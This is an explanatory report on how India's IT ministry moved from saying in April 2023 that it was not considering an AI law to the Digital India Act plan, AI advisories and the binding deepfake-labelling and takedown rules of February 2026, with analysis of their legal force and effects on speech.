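# India's April 2023 decision not to regulate AI, and the later push for AI and deepfake rules

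## What the IT minister told Parliament in April 2023

In April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, told Parliament that the government was not considering a law on artificial intelligence (AI). His ministry, known as MeitY, leads on technology regulation, and at the time he was also in charge of telecommunications and railways. Newspapers in India and abroad interpreted his statement as a decision not to regulate AI. But MeitY was already planning a wider internet law with provisions on AI, and it later wrote binding rules on deepfakes, which are pictures, audio or video made or altered with AI that convincingly show people doing or saying things they never did. By October 2026 Vaishnaw was saying that a law was needed to address AI's risks. How large a change that is depends on what the 2023 answer committed the government to, which in turn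 depends on Indian parliamentary procedure and internet law.

### Written answers, Acts, rules and advisories

Members of both houses of India's Parliament, the Lok Sabha (lower) and the Rajya Sabha (upper), put questions to ministers, who answer most of them only in writing. The ministry replies to each lettered part of a question in turn. In a typical example, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *AI Solution* (August 2023), the MP asks whether the government has a standard procedure for reviewing AI in its ministries, then asks for the details if it has one and the reason if it does not. Replies to questions like this tend to be short and literal, and to reuse the questioner's words. CeRAI, in *Indian MPs are also curious about AI*, counted roughly 80 to 100 questions on AI in the winter session of 2024 alone. A written answer records the government's position on the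 day, but it places no duty on any company and does not stop the government from changing its mind.

Legal duties come from Acts of Parliament and from rules. The main Act for online activity is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). An Act can empower a ministry to write rules that fill in the detail, and the ministry can bring them into force by publishing them in the official gazette, without a prior vote in Parliament. Rules bind companies as an Act does, but a court can strike them down if they exceed what the Act or the constitution allows. An advisory ranks below both and is a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them. Lawyers dispute what force an advisory has when the ministry uses it to ask for more than the law requires.

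Much of the IT Act's practical effect is on intermediaries, which are services such as social media platforms that carry or host what other people post. The Act exempts them from liability for their users' posts, an exemption lawyers call safe harbour. Binding rules from 2021 (the IT Rules) set the conditions for keeping it, as LatestLaws explains. A platform that ignores the conditions loses the exemption and may be held liable in court for its users' posts.

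### The answer of 5 April

Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* identifies the questioner as Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the Lok Sabha. Yadav asked what the government was doing to regulate the growth of AI. The news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) reported Vaishnaw's reply that evening, and Business Standard reproduced the report in *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth*.

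Vaishnaw's reply acknowledged that AI can make biased and discriminatory decisions, violate privacy and lack transparency, and that it can be unclear who is responsible when AI does harm. He pointed out that the government's National Strategy for AI had raised the same concerns in June 2018. In response, he said, public agencies had started to standardise responsible AI and promote good practice, and NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, had published a series of papers called Responsible AI for All. In the sentence that made the news, he said the government "is not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of ..." in India.

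In its answer, the ministry called AI a "significant and strategic area" and predicted a "kinetic effect for the growth of entrepreneurship and business", according to Lokmat Times' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023). The report also gives a figure of more than 1,900 Indian start-ups working on AI. The quoted parts of the answer do not argue that a law would do damage. Commentators made that argument later, usually as a worry about stifling innovation.

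Most of the rest was a list of programmes, which Business Standard and Inc42 give with figures:

- AIRAWAT, a shared computing platform for researchers and start-ups, then at the proof-of-concept stage. It had 200 petaflops of AI computing power (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second) and room to grow to five times that.
- AI computing on the government's own cloud, with 7 petaflops in Delhi and 5 in Kolkata.
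- An open data platform with about 601,000 sources from central and state departments.
- Digital India GENESIS, to fund 10,000 technology start-ups over five years, mainly in smaller cities.
- Bhashini, which builds AI tools for Indian languages, and a scheme to retrain IT workers in AI and other new fields.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister at MeitY, answered a separate question on ChatGPT by saying that such models had made great strides but still had many problems. CIO Insider India's *The Government is not Considering any Law to Regulate the Growth* reports that he also conceded that there were no guiding principles for ministries that build or use AI. The government had only encouraged them to be clear about what they wanted it for.

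### Why it drew attention

ChatGPT was four months old, and Analytics India Magazine's *India Backs Off on AI Regulation. But Why?* ranked India among the countries with the most users. Italy had just become the first Western country to ban the chatbot, on privacy grounds. The European Union was working on its draft AI Act, which the magazine expected that year. On 29 March, Kahn's (2023) *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* reported an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the creation of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology.

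On 3 April, two days before Vaishnaw's answer, Sridhar Vembu, who ran the software company Zoho, published a separate Indian letter on AI with Rajiv Kumar, a former vice-chairman of NITI Aayog, and Sharad Sharma, a co-founder of the iSPIRT Foundation, a think tank for the software industry. Metro Vaartha's *Eminent faces warn of catastrophic consequences of AI for humanity* quotes it at length. The signatories saw AI as a chance for a young, developing country to "pole-vault" over slow, linear growth, but feared that it could endanger millions of jobs "almost overnight" and might have catastrophic consequences for humanity. They wanted India to use the proposed pause to draw up "its own blueprint for AI development".

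Vaishnaw and Vembu were less opposed than several outlets implied by treating the minister's answer as a rebuff. The letter called for a national debate and, according to Inc42's *AI Could Be Potentially Catastrophic, Need Regulation To Tame It*, for India and the world to agree on rules to keep AI development within ethical limits. It did not call for any particular statute. On Twitter, Vembu alone went further, calling for strict openness requirements on AI, no monopolies, and a refusal to be intimidated by foreign providers who threatened to leave. The timing also fits poorly with a rebuff, because MPs normally have to file questions about two weeks ahead, so Yadav had probably asked before either letter came out.

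### Three readings of one sentence

People have taken Vaishnaw's sentence to mean that India planned no AI statute, that it would not limit AI's growth, or that it wanted no rules affecting AI at all. His wording supports some of these readings better than others.

The sentence most plainly means that the government planned no AI statute, since to "bring a law" in Indian parliamentary English is to put a bill before Parliament. But "is not considering" describes only the position on 5 April 2023, and the minister could have begun considering a law the next day without contradicting it. The sentence also does not clearly exclude a general internet law with a part on AI, such as the Digital India Act that MeitY had outlined in March. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, cite the answer and that outline as evidence that the government had "oscillated" between a hands-off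 and an interventionist approach. The answer and the outline are easier to reconcile if the answer concerned only a separate AI law.

The odd phrase "regulating the growth" is harder to interpret and seems to come from the question. Read literally, it means restraining AI development, for example by requiring a company to get a licence before it trains a model, or by imposing the halt that the Future of Life Institute wanted. The answer supports the reading that the government was not considering any such restraint, again only for the time being. It does not rule out other constraints that might happen to slow AI companies down. The same reply mentioned a draft National Data Governance Policy, on which the government had finished consulting. According to Inc42, the policy was to set a regulatory benchmark for access to data.

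The broadest reading, that AI would be free of rules, came more from the headlines than from the minister's answer. PTI's opening line split his sentence into two denials, one of a law and one of any "plans to regulate the growth" of AI. Other outlets then dropped the word "growth". Singh (2023), in *'No regulations for Artificial Intelligence in India'*, put that phrase in quotation marks in the headline, though it does not appear in the answer as PTI quoted it. The technology site Gizmodo told foreign readers that India had no plans to regulate AI. By August, Mehra (2023), in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, described the April position simply as "no regulation".

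MeitY had denied this twice in the preceding nine weeks. On 3 February, Chandrasekhar told the Rajya Sabha that India had no specific regulation for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, but that AI was "governed through laws and policies" on privacy, data protection, intellectual property and cyber security (Ministry of Electronics & IT, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). On 3 April, the day of the Vembu letter, Jawhar Sircar, an opposition MP, asked about deepfakes and China's new rules on them. Chandrasekhar replied that the IT Rules already oblige platforms to exercise due diligence, and that those that fail to do so lose safe harbour (Bhattacharjee, *Rules on AI cast specific obligation on intermediaries for safeguarding users*, 2023). He added that MeitY had reminded the largest platforms, in a February advisory, to take down impersonations within the time the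 IT Rules allow.

The ministry's position that spring was that general law applied to AI and that no special law was coming. The first claim was somewhat overstated. Analytics India Magazine noted that the general data protection law that would bind AI developers was still a draft bill, and according to Chandrasekhar, there were no guiding principles for the government's own use of AI. Some existing law clearly applied, but whether it was enough is a separate question.

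### The IT Rules change the next day

On 6 April, a day after the answer, MeitY amended the IT Rules. According to a later answer to the Rajya Sabha (2023), the ministry had taken charge of online gaming on 23 December 2022 and opened a draft for consultation on 2 January, so the amendment was not a response to Yadav or Vembu. It still shows that the government was prepared to amend existing rules while it had no AI law under consideration.

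The amendment covered gaming and false information about the government. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2023* (2023) provided for industry bodies that would check games played for money and approve only those that involved no wagering on an outcome. Sites offering approved games had to verify a player's identity before taking a deposit, and could not lend players money. Intermediaries also had to make reasonable efforts not to host information about "any business of the Central Government" that an official fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. Those that failed to do so risked losing safe harbour. India Education Diary's *Government Notifies Amendments to the Information Technology* (2023), a reprint of the ministry's press release, gives the aim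 as greater due diligence by gaming and social media companies.

Neither part worked as designed. The gaming duties were to start three months after the ministry designated at least three industry bodies, unless it chose an earlier date. Mohanty and Sahu found in late 2024 that the government had turned down several proposals from the industry and left a regulatory vacuum. According to the Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, the comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines challenged the fact-check unit in court. The Bombay High Court struck the provision down in September 2024. Bawa (2026), in *'Important Issue' : Supreme Court Agrees To Hear Union's Challenge*, reports that the Supreme Court agreed in March 2026 to hear the government's appeal but would not suspend the High Court's judgment in the meantime.

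The amendment never mentions AI, so it is weak evidence of any wish to regulate AI specifically. But it counts against the idea that "no law" meant no rules. MeitY placed new duties on online services without a new Act, and those duties applied however the content was made. A false notice about a government scheme fell under the fact-check clause whether a person or a chatbot had written it. One small change of wording may matter more for AI than either of the amendment's main subjects. The older text required intermediaries to get their users not to host forbidden material, and the new text adds that an intermediary must also refrain "by itself". On its face, this covers a platform's own output, including what its AI tools produce.

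All of this applies only to intermediaries, though. In 2026, according to Outlook India, another junior minister at MeitY, Jitin Prasada, told the Lok Sabha that the IT Act is technology-neutral and that an AI service may or may not count as an intermediary, depending on what it does. A chatbot built into a social network might fall under the IT Rules. But if a company trains a model and sells it to a bank for screening loan applicants, it doesn't host users' posts, and it is hard to see what the IT Rules of April 2023 required of it.

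## The Digital India Act plan and whether policy reversed in 2023

When Vaishnaw gave his answer, MeitY was already planning a law that might have covered the bank's loan-screening model. Four weeks earlier, on 9 March 2023, Chandrasekhar had presented the outline of a Digital India Act to lawyers, technology companies and others in Bengaluru. The Act was to replace the IT Act and included a part on AI.

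### What the slides proposed

Chandrasekhar's main complaint about the IT Act was its age. His slides, *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023), compare the 5.5 million Indians online in 2000 with 850 million in 2023. The Act was written for the narrow purpose of giving legal recognition to electronic records, transactions and signatures. It came before social media and e-commerce as Indians now know them, and it treated intermediaries as a single type of business. An annex to the slides lists the Act's gaps, including a lack of adequate rules for emerging technology and for assessing "high risk automated-decision making systems".

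The main proposal on AI, a single bullet point, is "Definition and Regulation of hi-risk AI systems" through a "legal, institutional quality testing framework". The framework was to examine "regulatory models, algorithmic accountability, zero-day threat & vulnerability assessment" and "AI based ad-targeting, content moderation etc." (A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers can exploit before the maker has a fix.) The wording makes it hard to tell whether the ministry meant to test AI systems or to study ways of regulating them. The slides do not define "hi-risk", name a regulator or require testing before a product goes on sale. The next bullet point, on spy-camera glasses and wearable devices, is much firmer, proposing stringent regulation "before market entry".

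Several other proposals would have affected AI. Users were to gain a right against discrimination and "Rights against automated decision making". Digital companies would have had to assess their risks periodically and be open about how their algorithms work. The ministry also promised to "safeguard innovation" in AI, robotics and other new fields. Khaitan & Co (2023), a law firm working from a briefing rather than a bill, told clients five days later that the development and deployment of AI might face "rigorous requirements", and that some duties might extend to online businesses that are not intermediaries. That extension would have been significant because the IT Rules cover little beyond intermediaries and online publishers.

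Under the plan, Parliament would pass a framework of principles, and MeitY would then write and update the detailed rules. MeitY could therefore have set most of AI companies' obligations without a prior vote in Parliament.

### Safe harbour and control of speech

One slide reads, "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" According to The Hindu, Chandrasekhar argued at the launch that platforms had "morphed into multiple types of participants" that needed different guardrails. He proposed separate rules for each class of intermediary and listed AI as one class. *TechTicker Issue 46*, a legal newsletter, reported that the ministry might consider a service's risks, its number of users and what it offered. Khaitan & Co expected safe harbour to survive, with conditions that varied by type of service.

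At a discussion held by the Broadband India Forum, an industry policy group, civil society groups, companies and think tanks objected to scrapping safe harbour protection. According to *Stakeholders Air Reservation Over Government's Plan to Remove Safe Harbour Provisions*, they called it "core to the possibilities of the internet" but were willing to accept conditions on it.

Their objection was about liability, but it also bears on state control of speech. A platform that may be liable for any user's post has good reason to delete whatever could cause trouble. If the ministry also writes the conditions for protection from liability, it gains influence over what platforms delete. Four weeks after the slides, MeitY provided for a government fact-check unit that relied on this pressure. The slides also give critics some grounds for concern. On one, the ministry notes that WhatsApp had banned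 9.72 million Indian accounts and that YouTube and Meta had made large numbers of removals, then comments "that's not enough". Another is titled "Weaponisation of disinformation in the name of Free Speech".

Chandrasekhar presented the platforms as the threat to speech. "Fundamental speech rights cannot be violated by any platform," he said at the launch, though he added that weaponised disinformation was not the same as free speech. The slides propose to regulate platforms' "discretionary moderation" of fake news in line with the constitutional right to free expression. This responds to fears of arbitrary deletion by companies, but does not help with posts that companies delete because the government wants them gone. Punjab Kesari's *Claims of curbing dissent under IT Rules a 'myth'* reports that in 2026 MeitY's secretary, its top civil servant, dismissed claims of curbing dissent as a "myth",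 but he was defending draft changes to the IT Rules, not the Digital India Act.

### Regulating "through the prism of user harm"

On 23 May 2023, at a second consultation in Mumbai, Chandrasekhar said the bill would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm", according to The Hindu's *Digital India Bill draft to be released in June*. It would set out "no go areas" for the technology and create guardrails for high-risk systems. BusinessWorld's *MoS Chandrasekhar Says AI Will Be Regulated Only To Prevent User Harm* quotes him as saying that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies. *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases* reports that the government did not intend to ban any innovation unless it was linked to user harm. He does not seem to have listed the no-go areas, although he mentioned misinformation and deepfakes as problems the Act would deal with.

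Suppose a lender uses AI to score loan applicants, and the system rejects women twice as often as men with the same income and repayment record. A government that wanted to regulate AI's growth would intervene when companies build AI, for example by requiring a licence to train the largest models. That rule probably wouldn't apply to the lender, because loan scoring doesn't need a model anywhere near the size of GPT-4, and limiting model size wouldn't affect whether women get loans. Requiring a licence for every AI system would cover the lender, but it would also cover systems such as spam filters.

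Under the user-harm approach, anyone could build the scoring system, and the law would cover its effects on people. If discriminatory refusal of credit were a no-go area, a lender that discriminated would be breaking the law however simple or advanced its software was. But the discrimination would be hard to detect, because a woman who is refused a loan sees only her own rejection, not the pattern across thousands of applicants. Many women would have gone without credit by the time somebody found that pattern. A legal expert whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed made the same objection more generally, arguing that the law should respond to risk because a rule that applies only after harm occurs comes too late for the people affected.

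The slides' proposal on high-risk AI could have applied earlier in the process. Mohanty and Sahu include lending and credit scoring among the uses generally classed as high-risk. If India had classed them the same way, the lender might have had to test its system for bias before using it and periodically afterward. A rejected applicant might have been able to invoke her right against automated decisions and ask for a person to review her case. Chandrasekhar's guardrails for high-risk systems suggest that he also wanted some of this, so his approach probably combined bans on harmful results with precautions for a small class of systems. Without a bill, it is impossible to say how much of each he intended.

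He also said that the Act would let sectoral regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI, the central bank), add their own safeguards. The RBI has since acted on loan scoring without the Act. According to Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, it published draft guidance in June 2026 on managing the risks of models, which covers AI used by banks and other lenders, including models from outside firms.

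### Whether policy reversed

Mehra, a professor of engineering and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, described these statements as a "U-turn". In his account, the government said in April that it would not regulate AI and then, two months later, that it would do so through the Digital India Act. The order of events makes this hard to accept:

- 9 March: Chandrasekhar outlines the Act, including regulation of high-risk AI.
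- 5 April: Vaishnaw tells Parliament that the government is not considering an AI law.
- 16 May: Vaishnaw says that the government is considering a framework for platforms such as ChatGPT, and that it would draft any law together with like-minded countries.
- 23 May: Chandrasekhar promises a draft of the Digital India bill in the first week of June.
- 9 June: Chandrasekhar repeats the "prism of user harm" line, which Mehra quotes as the explanation for the U-turn.

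The Digital India Act plan, which Mehra took for a new position, predated the April answer it supposedly reversed. Chandrasekhar also continued to rule out a separate AI law. "We are not going to regulate AI but we will create guardrails," he said on 23 May, as quoted in OrissaPOST's *Digital India Act to curb high-risk AI, enable startup innovation* (2023). He added that there would be "no separate legislation", but that part of the Digital India Act would address high-risk AI. His first statement is confusing, because guardrails in an Act of Parliament are a form of regulation. His second fits the narrow reading of the April answer, as a denial of plans for a separate AI law.

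On 9 June he went further and dated the user-harm philosophy to 2014, according to Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). Ministers like to claim consistency, so this alone deserves little weight, but the March slides show that the plan for AI predated the answer.

Vaishnaw's statement of 16 May is better evidence of a change. He raised concerns about copyright and biased algorithms, according to Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023). When the newspaper asked whether the subject would need separate regulation, it paraphrased him as saying that it would "flow into that direction". That is hard to square with his answer to Parliament six weeks earlier. But he was talking about what all countries would "ultimately" have to work out together, he mentioned no bill or date, and a week later his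 junior minister ruled out a separate law. At most, Vaishnaw had started to consider regulation that he was not considering in April, and the wording of his April answer left him free to do so.

Mohanty and Sahu attribute the mixed signals to "multiple, differing views within the establishment". They describe MeitY as favouring a light touch while some others in government wanted more regulation. One official suggested that another agency was behind a strict AI advisory that MeitY issued in March 2024. This account is plausible for 2024 but explains less about 2023, because the disagreements they describe are largely between MeitY and other parts of the government, while the statements of spring 2023 all came from MeitY's own two ministers. Vaishnaw and Chandrasekhar may have disagreed in May, when one hinted at separate regulation and the other ruled it out, but that is a guess based on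 two press reports.

A simpler explanation is that MeitY had the same plan all spring, to put some AI provisions into a general internet law. Its ministers stressed the absence of an AI law to reassure start-ups and the guardrails to reassure users. Vaishnaw's remark in May does not fit this explanation perfectly, but it led to no visible change in the plan.

The case for a reversal is stronger in 2026. As late as December 2025, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, was saying that India would rely on existing laws (Singh, 2025, *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled*). Vaishnaw then called for a new AI law in June 2026, which *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law, reversing MeitY's own position* (Azdhan, 2026) described as a reversal of both the ministry's position and his 2023 reply to Parliament. Krishnan presented it as continuity, telling reporters that he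 and Vaishnaw had both said before that they would look at AI regulation "when the time is right" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

### No published draft

The bill that Chandrasekhar had promised for early June 2023 did not appear. In December he said, "We have the draft ready," but he thought Parliament could not pass it before the 2024 general election. According to Rediff's *Digital India Act won't be in place before 2024 election* (2023), he said that the prime minister insisted on extensive consultation for every digital law and that too little time remained. An undated headline on the government's Digital India website quotes him as saying the draft "will be out soon".

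Mandal and Rishikaa (2025) wrote in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, a guide for lawyers, that nobody had yet circulated a draft of the Act, so they described it from the 2023 presentation. In December 2025, Singh's headline called the Act "stalled". As of early December 2026, MeitY does not appear to have published a draft.

The ministry may have lost interest in the Digital India Act because amending the IT Act would be quicker than replacing it. Mohanty and Sahu reported in late 2024 that it was considering an amendment. Nadkarni suggested in July 2026 that the AI law Vaishnaw now wanted might become part of a revision of the IT Act. On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. It had not come out by 6 December, and the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models for the delay, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI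 models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

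## Deepfakes and the move from advisories to binding rules

The Digital India Act never became a bill, but MeitY eventually made binding rules on deepfakes, one of the AI problems Chandrasekhar had wanted the Act to cover. Deepfakes became a political issue in November 2023, and the ministry relied mostly on advisories for two years before the rules took effect in February 2026.

### November 2023

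Early that month, a deepfake of the actress Rashmika Mandanna stepping into a lift spread across Indian social media. Someone had put her face on footage of another woman. The Bollywood star Amitabh Bachchan flagged the video and called for regulation, according to Asia News Network's *New regulation to tackle deepfake soon, platforms to be held accountable* (2023). Delhi Police opened a case within days, using existing offences such as forgery and identity theft, and in January 2024 they arrested a 24-year-old man in Andhra Pradesh. They said he ran a fan page for Mandanna and had made the video to gain followers. Police found a suspect without any new law, but by then the video had been circulating for more than two months.

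On 17 November Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned journalists about deepfakes and mentioned a video that appeared to show him dancing the garba, a Gujarati folk dance. Fact-checkers later identified the dancer as an actor who looks like him. The video misled people without any AI, so a rule about AI-made content would not have covered it.

Vaishnaw met social media platforms, AI companies, academics and the industry body Nasscom on 23 November. They discussed detecting deepfakes, stopping people from posting them or stopping them from going viral, letting users report them, and raising public awareness. Vaishnaw called deepfakes a threat to democracy and said the companies agreed that deepfakes were not free speech. He wanted to hold both creators and platforms accountable. According to Outlook Business' *IT Ministry To Draft Regulations On Deepfakes*, he said that drafting of the regulations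 would begin that day, that "clear actionable items" would follow within about ten days, and that the result might be a new law or an amendment to an existing one.

The claim about free speech was too broad. India's constitution lets the state restrict speech on listed grounds, such as defamation, decency and public order, but not for falsity alone. A fake nude or a fake call to riot falls under one of those grounds, but a comedian's imitation of a minister may not. The ministry's own rules later allowed most realistic AI content if it carried a label.

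### Advisories in place of rules

MeitY had published no draft rules by the end of 2023. On 7 November, before the meeting, it had sent platforms an advisory reminding them to remove reported deepfakes within the time the IT Rules allowed. It sent another on 26 December, telling intermediaries to explain clearly to users what content the IT Rules prohibit, when they register and when they log in or upload something. Both advisories mostly repeated what the rules already required. In January 2024 Chandrasekhar said amended rules would come within seven or eight days, but the ministry did not publish a draft until October 2025.

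The advisory of 1 March 2024 went much further. In it, MeitY told intermediaries and platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to people in India. They also had to warn users that such a model might be wrong, label synthetic media that could serve as misinformation, and report back within 15 days. A week earlier, Google's Gemini chatbot had answered a question about whether Modi was a fascist, and Chandrasekhar said the answer broke the IT Rules.

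The ministry did not define "unreliable", and every large language model makes mistakes. It also did not say what an applicant had to prove or how soon officials would decide. A start-up with a tutoring chatbot that got one answer in twenty wrong could not tell whether it needed permission, or how to get it. Founders and investors in India and the United States attacked the advisory as a licensing system that would drive AI companies away. On 4 March Chandrasekhar said that it was aimed at large platforms and did not apply to start-ups, though the text contained no such exception.

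On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the request for permission and the 15-day report but kept the labels and warnings. For two weeks the ministry had asked for something close to a restraint on the growth of AI, though Vaishnaw had told Parliament in April 2023 that the government was not considering one.

Companies that ignored the advisory of 1 March would not have been breaking a law. An advisory can restate a duty in the IT Act or the IT Rules but cannot create one, and neither the Act nor the Rules required permission for an AI model. A platform that ignores an advisory still risks an argument in court that it failed to exercise due diligence and so lost safe harbour. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may also comply even if its lawyers think it doesn't have to.

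In March 2026 the ministry proposed to make its advisories binding. MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders* (2026) contains a draft rule that would require intermediaries to comply with its written advisories, clarifications and guidelines as part of the due diligence that safe harbour depends on. MeitY calls the change "clarificatory and procedural", but platforms that can now risk ignoring an advisory would lose that choice. Each advisory would have to name its legal basis and be consistent with the Act and the rules. The 2024 permission requirement would probably have failed that test because there was no provision to cite. Comments closed on 14 April, and it is unclear whether the ministry adopted the rule.

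### The draft of October 2025

On 22 October 2025, nearly 23 months after Vaishnaw promised to start drafting, MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules. It covered "synthetically generated information", defined as information that someone creates or alters with a computer so that it "reasonably appears to be authentic or true". In the IT Act, "information" includes text as well as pictures and sound, so the draft, read literally, applied to an AI-written email or a holiday photo with a brightened sky.

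Services that let users make synthetic content would have had to label it and embed a permanent identifier in it. Social media platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India would also have had to ask uploaders whether their content was synthetic and check the answer by technical means.

The label had to cover at least 10% of the visual display or, for audio, the first 10% of the running time. On a video frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is a full-width strip 108 pixels high or a square in the corner with sides of about 455 pixels. An audio label would have taken up the first 6 seconds of a one-minute clip, or the first 6 minutes of an hour-long podcast with a cloned voice, unless MeitY meant only that a notice must come somewhere within that first 10%.

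Requiring a label to cover a fixed share of the image makes compliance easy to check and prevents tiny, faint labels. But the requirement applies equally to a fake speech by a prime minister and to a film scene in which a studio has made an actor look younger, and a label of that size would spoil the film.

### The rules of February 2026

MeitY issued the final rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect on 20 February. They dropped the 10% requirement. Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the label instead only has to be "prominent". For audio, the service must put a spoken disclosure before the content, with no set length.

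The definition also became narrower. According to SCC Online (2026), it now covers only audio, images and video that appear real and show a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. It excludes routine editing such as colour correction, the good-faith preparation of documents and teaching materials, and changes made only for accessibility or translation. It therefore covers a cloned voice but not the brightened holiday photo or the email. It also doesn't cover plain text, such as a false notice about a government scheme written by a chatbot, though other parts of the IT Rules may still apply to such a notice.

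What a service must do depends on the content. If it offers tools for making synthetic media, it must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from making or sharing certain kinds:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and other obscene content
- false documents and electronic records
- content that helps people obtain or make explosives or weapons
- deceptive depictions of a real person or event.

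Other synthetic content may stay up, but the service must label it and, where technically feasible, embed permanent data that identifies the tool used to make it. The service must not let users remove the label or the data. Large social media platforms must also ask users to declare before publication whether their content is synthetic, verify the declaration and label the content if it is.

The Mandanna video would have been prohibited because it deceptively showed a real person. The platform would have had to remove it rather than label it.

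The rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content and answering complaints. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, gives the old and new limits:

| What starts the clock | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, morphed images or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
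| Other requests to remove prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Other user complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

A platform that receives a government notice at 11 in the morning must therefore act by 2 in the afternoon. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) points out that the new limits apply to all content, not only AI-made posts. The government presented the rule as an answer to deepfakes, but it also sped up the removal of ordinary text and photographs.

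The rules contain no fine for platforms. A platform that knowingly permits or promotes prohibited synthetic content, or fails to act on it, is treated as having failed its due diligence and may lose safe harbour. Users who make unlawful deepfakes face punishment under existing criminal laws, and the services must remind users of this every three months. Two of these passages first cited the new code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code, and MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected them on 26 February.

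All these duties fall on intermediaries, a broad term that, according to the law firm Freshfields, includes telecom operators, web hosts, search engines and online marketplaces. But someone who downloads an open model and makes a deepfake on a home computer is not using an intermediary's tool, so no service has to label the deepfake when it is made. The rules can apply only once it is on a platform, which has to rely on the uploader's honesty or its own detection.

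### Satire, detection and short deadlines

Singh reports a worry that platforms will rely on automated systems to meet the deadlines, and that these will delete parody, satire and political commentary along with deepfakes. The exclusions in the definition do not mention satire. A comedian might make a realistic video of a finance minister announcing an absurd tax. If it were clearly labelled, hardly anyone would be deceived, so the rules arguably allow it to stay up. But the platform has to make that judgement, and it could lose its safe harbour if it wrongly leaves the video up. MeitY has promised that platforms will not lose their safe harbour for removing content under the rules, including by automated means. It says this will encourage them to act against unlawful content, but the promise also makes deletion the safer choice in doubtful cases.

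Detection is another weak point. In November 2023, a reporter asked Vaishnaw how the rules would work on encrypted services such as WhatsApp. He answered that the professors at the meeting had said detecting deepfakes was "no longer a difficult task". In August 2026, the junior minister Jitin Prasada was still listing government-supported projects to build detectors, including one to detect cloned voices in real time, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

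Even a good detector wrongly flags many uploads when most of them are genuine. Suppose a platform receives 10 million uploads a day, 1% of them synthetic, and its detector classifies both synthetic and genuine uploads with 95% accuracy. It would catch 95,000 synthetic uploads and miss 5,000, but it would also flag 495,000 genuine ones, so about five in six flags would be wrong. If a flag leads only to a label, the harm is limited, though a false "AI-generated" label on a real video of police violence would be serious. The rules soften the duty by requiring "reasonable" and "proportionate" checks, so a platform would presumably not lose its protection over one missed deepfake.

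Officials defend the deadlines by saying that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. This is convincing for intimate images, because the victim suffers more with every hour and a moderator can usually see what an image shows without legal advice. It is less convincing for alleged defamation or contempt of court, where the legality of a post depends on facts and law that nobody can settle in three hours. The government responds that someone senior has already considered the matter, since the police officer who authorises a notice must be at least a deputy inspector general and must give reasons.

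The rank requirement may not always be followed in practice. The journalist Sachin Gupta received two notices about posts on X and says they were sent by police inspectors, who are several ranks below the required level. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that senior officers in both districts told Gupta they knew nothing about the notices.

People whose posts are removed can complain to the platform's grievance officer and then to a government appeal forum, as Prasada told the Lok Sabha. But the platform has three hours to remove a post and, if the ordinary limit for complaints applies, seven days to answer the person who wrote it. A post removed on the eve of an election could therefore be restored only after the vote, even if the appeal succeeds. Outlook India's *AI, Anonymity and Accountability* raises the concern that platforms may disclose users' identities.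 The rules allow this where the law requires it, particularly when the complainant is the victim. Disclosure helps the target of a sexual deepfake find out who made it, but it could also expose an anonymous critic to a powerful complainant.

### Automated removal reaches the courts

The provision with the largest visible effect so far has little to do with AI-made content. Before February, the IT Rules required large platforms to "endeavour" to use automated tools against content they had already removed. These platforms must now find and remove anything "exactly identical" to content they took down after an order. According to *What is Modi's automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026), the rules also require human oversight and periodic checks of the tools for accuracy and bias.

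Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India under local law in the first half of 2026, about 130 times the 41,357 of the previous six months. It attributes the jump to automated detection of "100% identical copies" rather than to more legal requests. Google received requests covering more than 65,000 items in the same period, its highest figure yet, but does not say how it uses automated tools. X has not published recent figures. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) adds that authorities sent platforms about 298,000 web addresses between March and July through Sahyog, the government's portal for takedown notices.

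These numbers show that Meta is carrying out the copy-removal duty on a huge scale, but not how many of the items were deepfakes, how many were lawful, or how often platforms label synthetic content. The authorities have not provided this information either. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) describes a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices that went unanswered, and only one police station replied to questions sent to Delhi Police.

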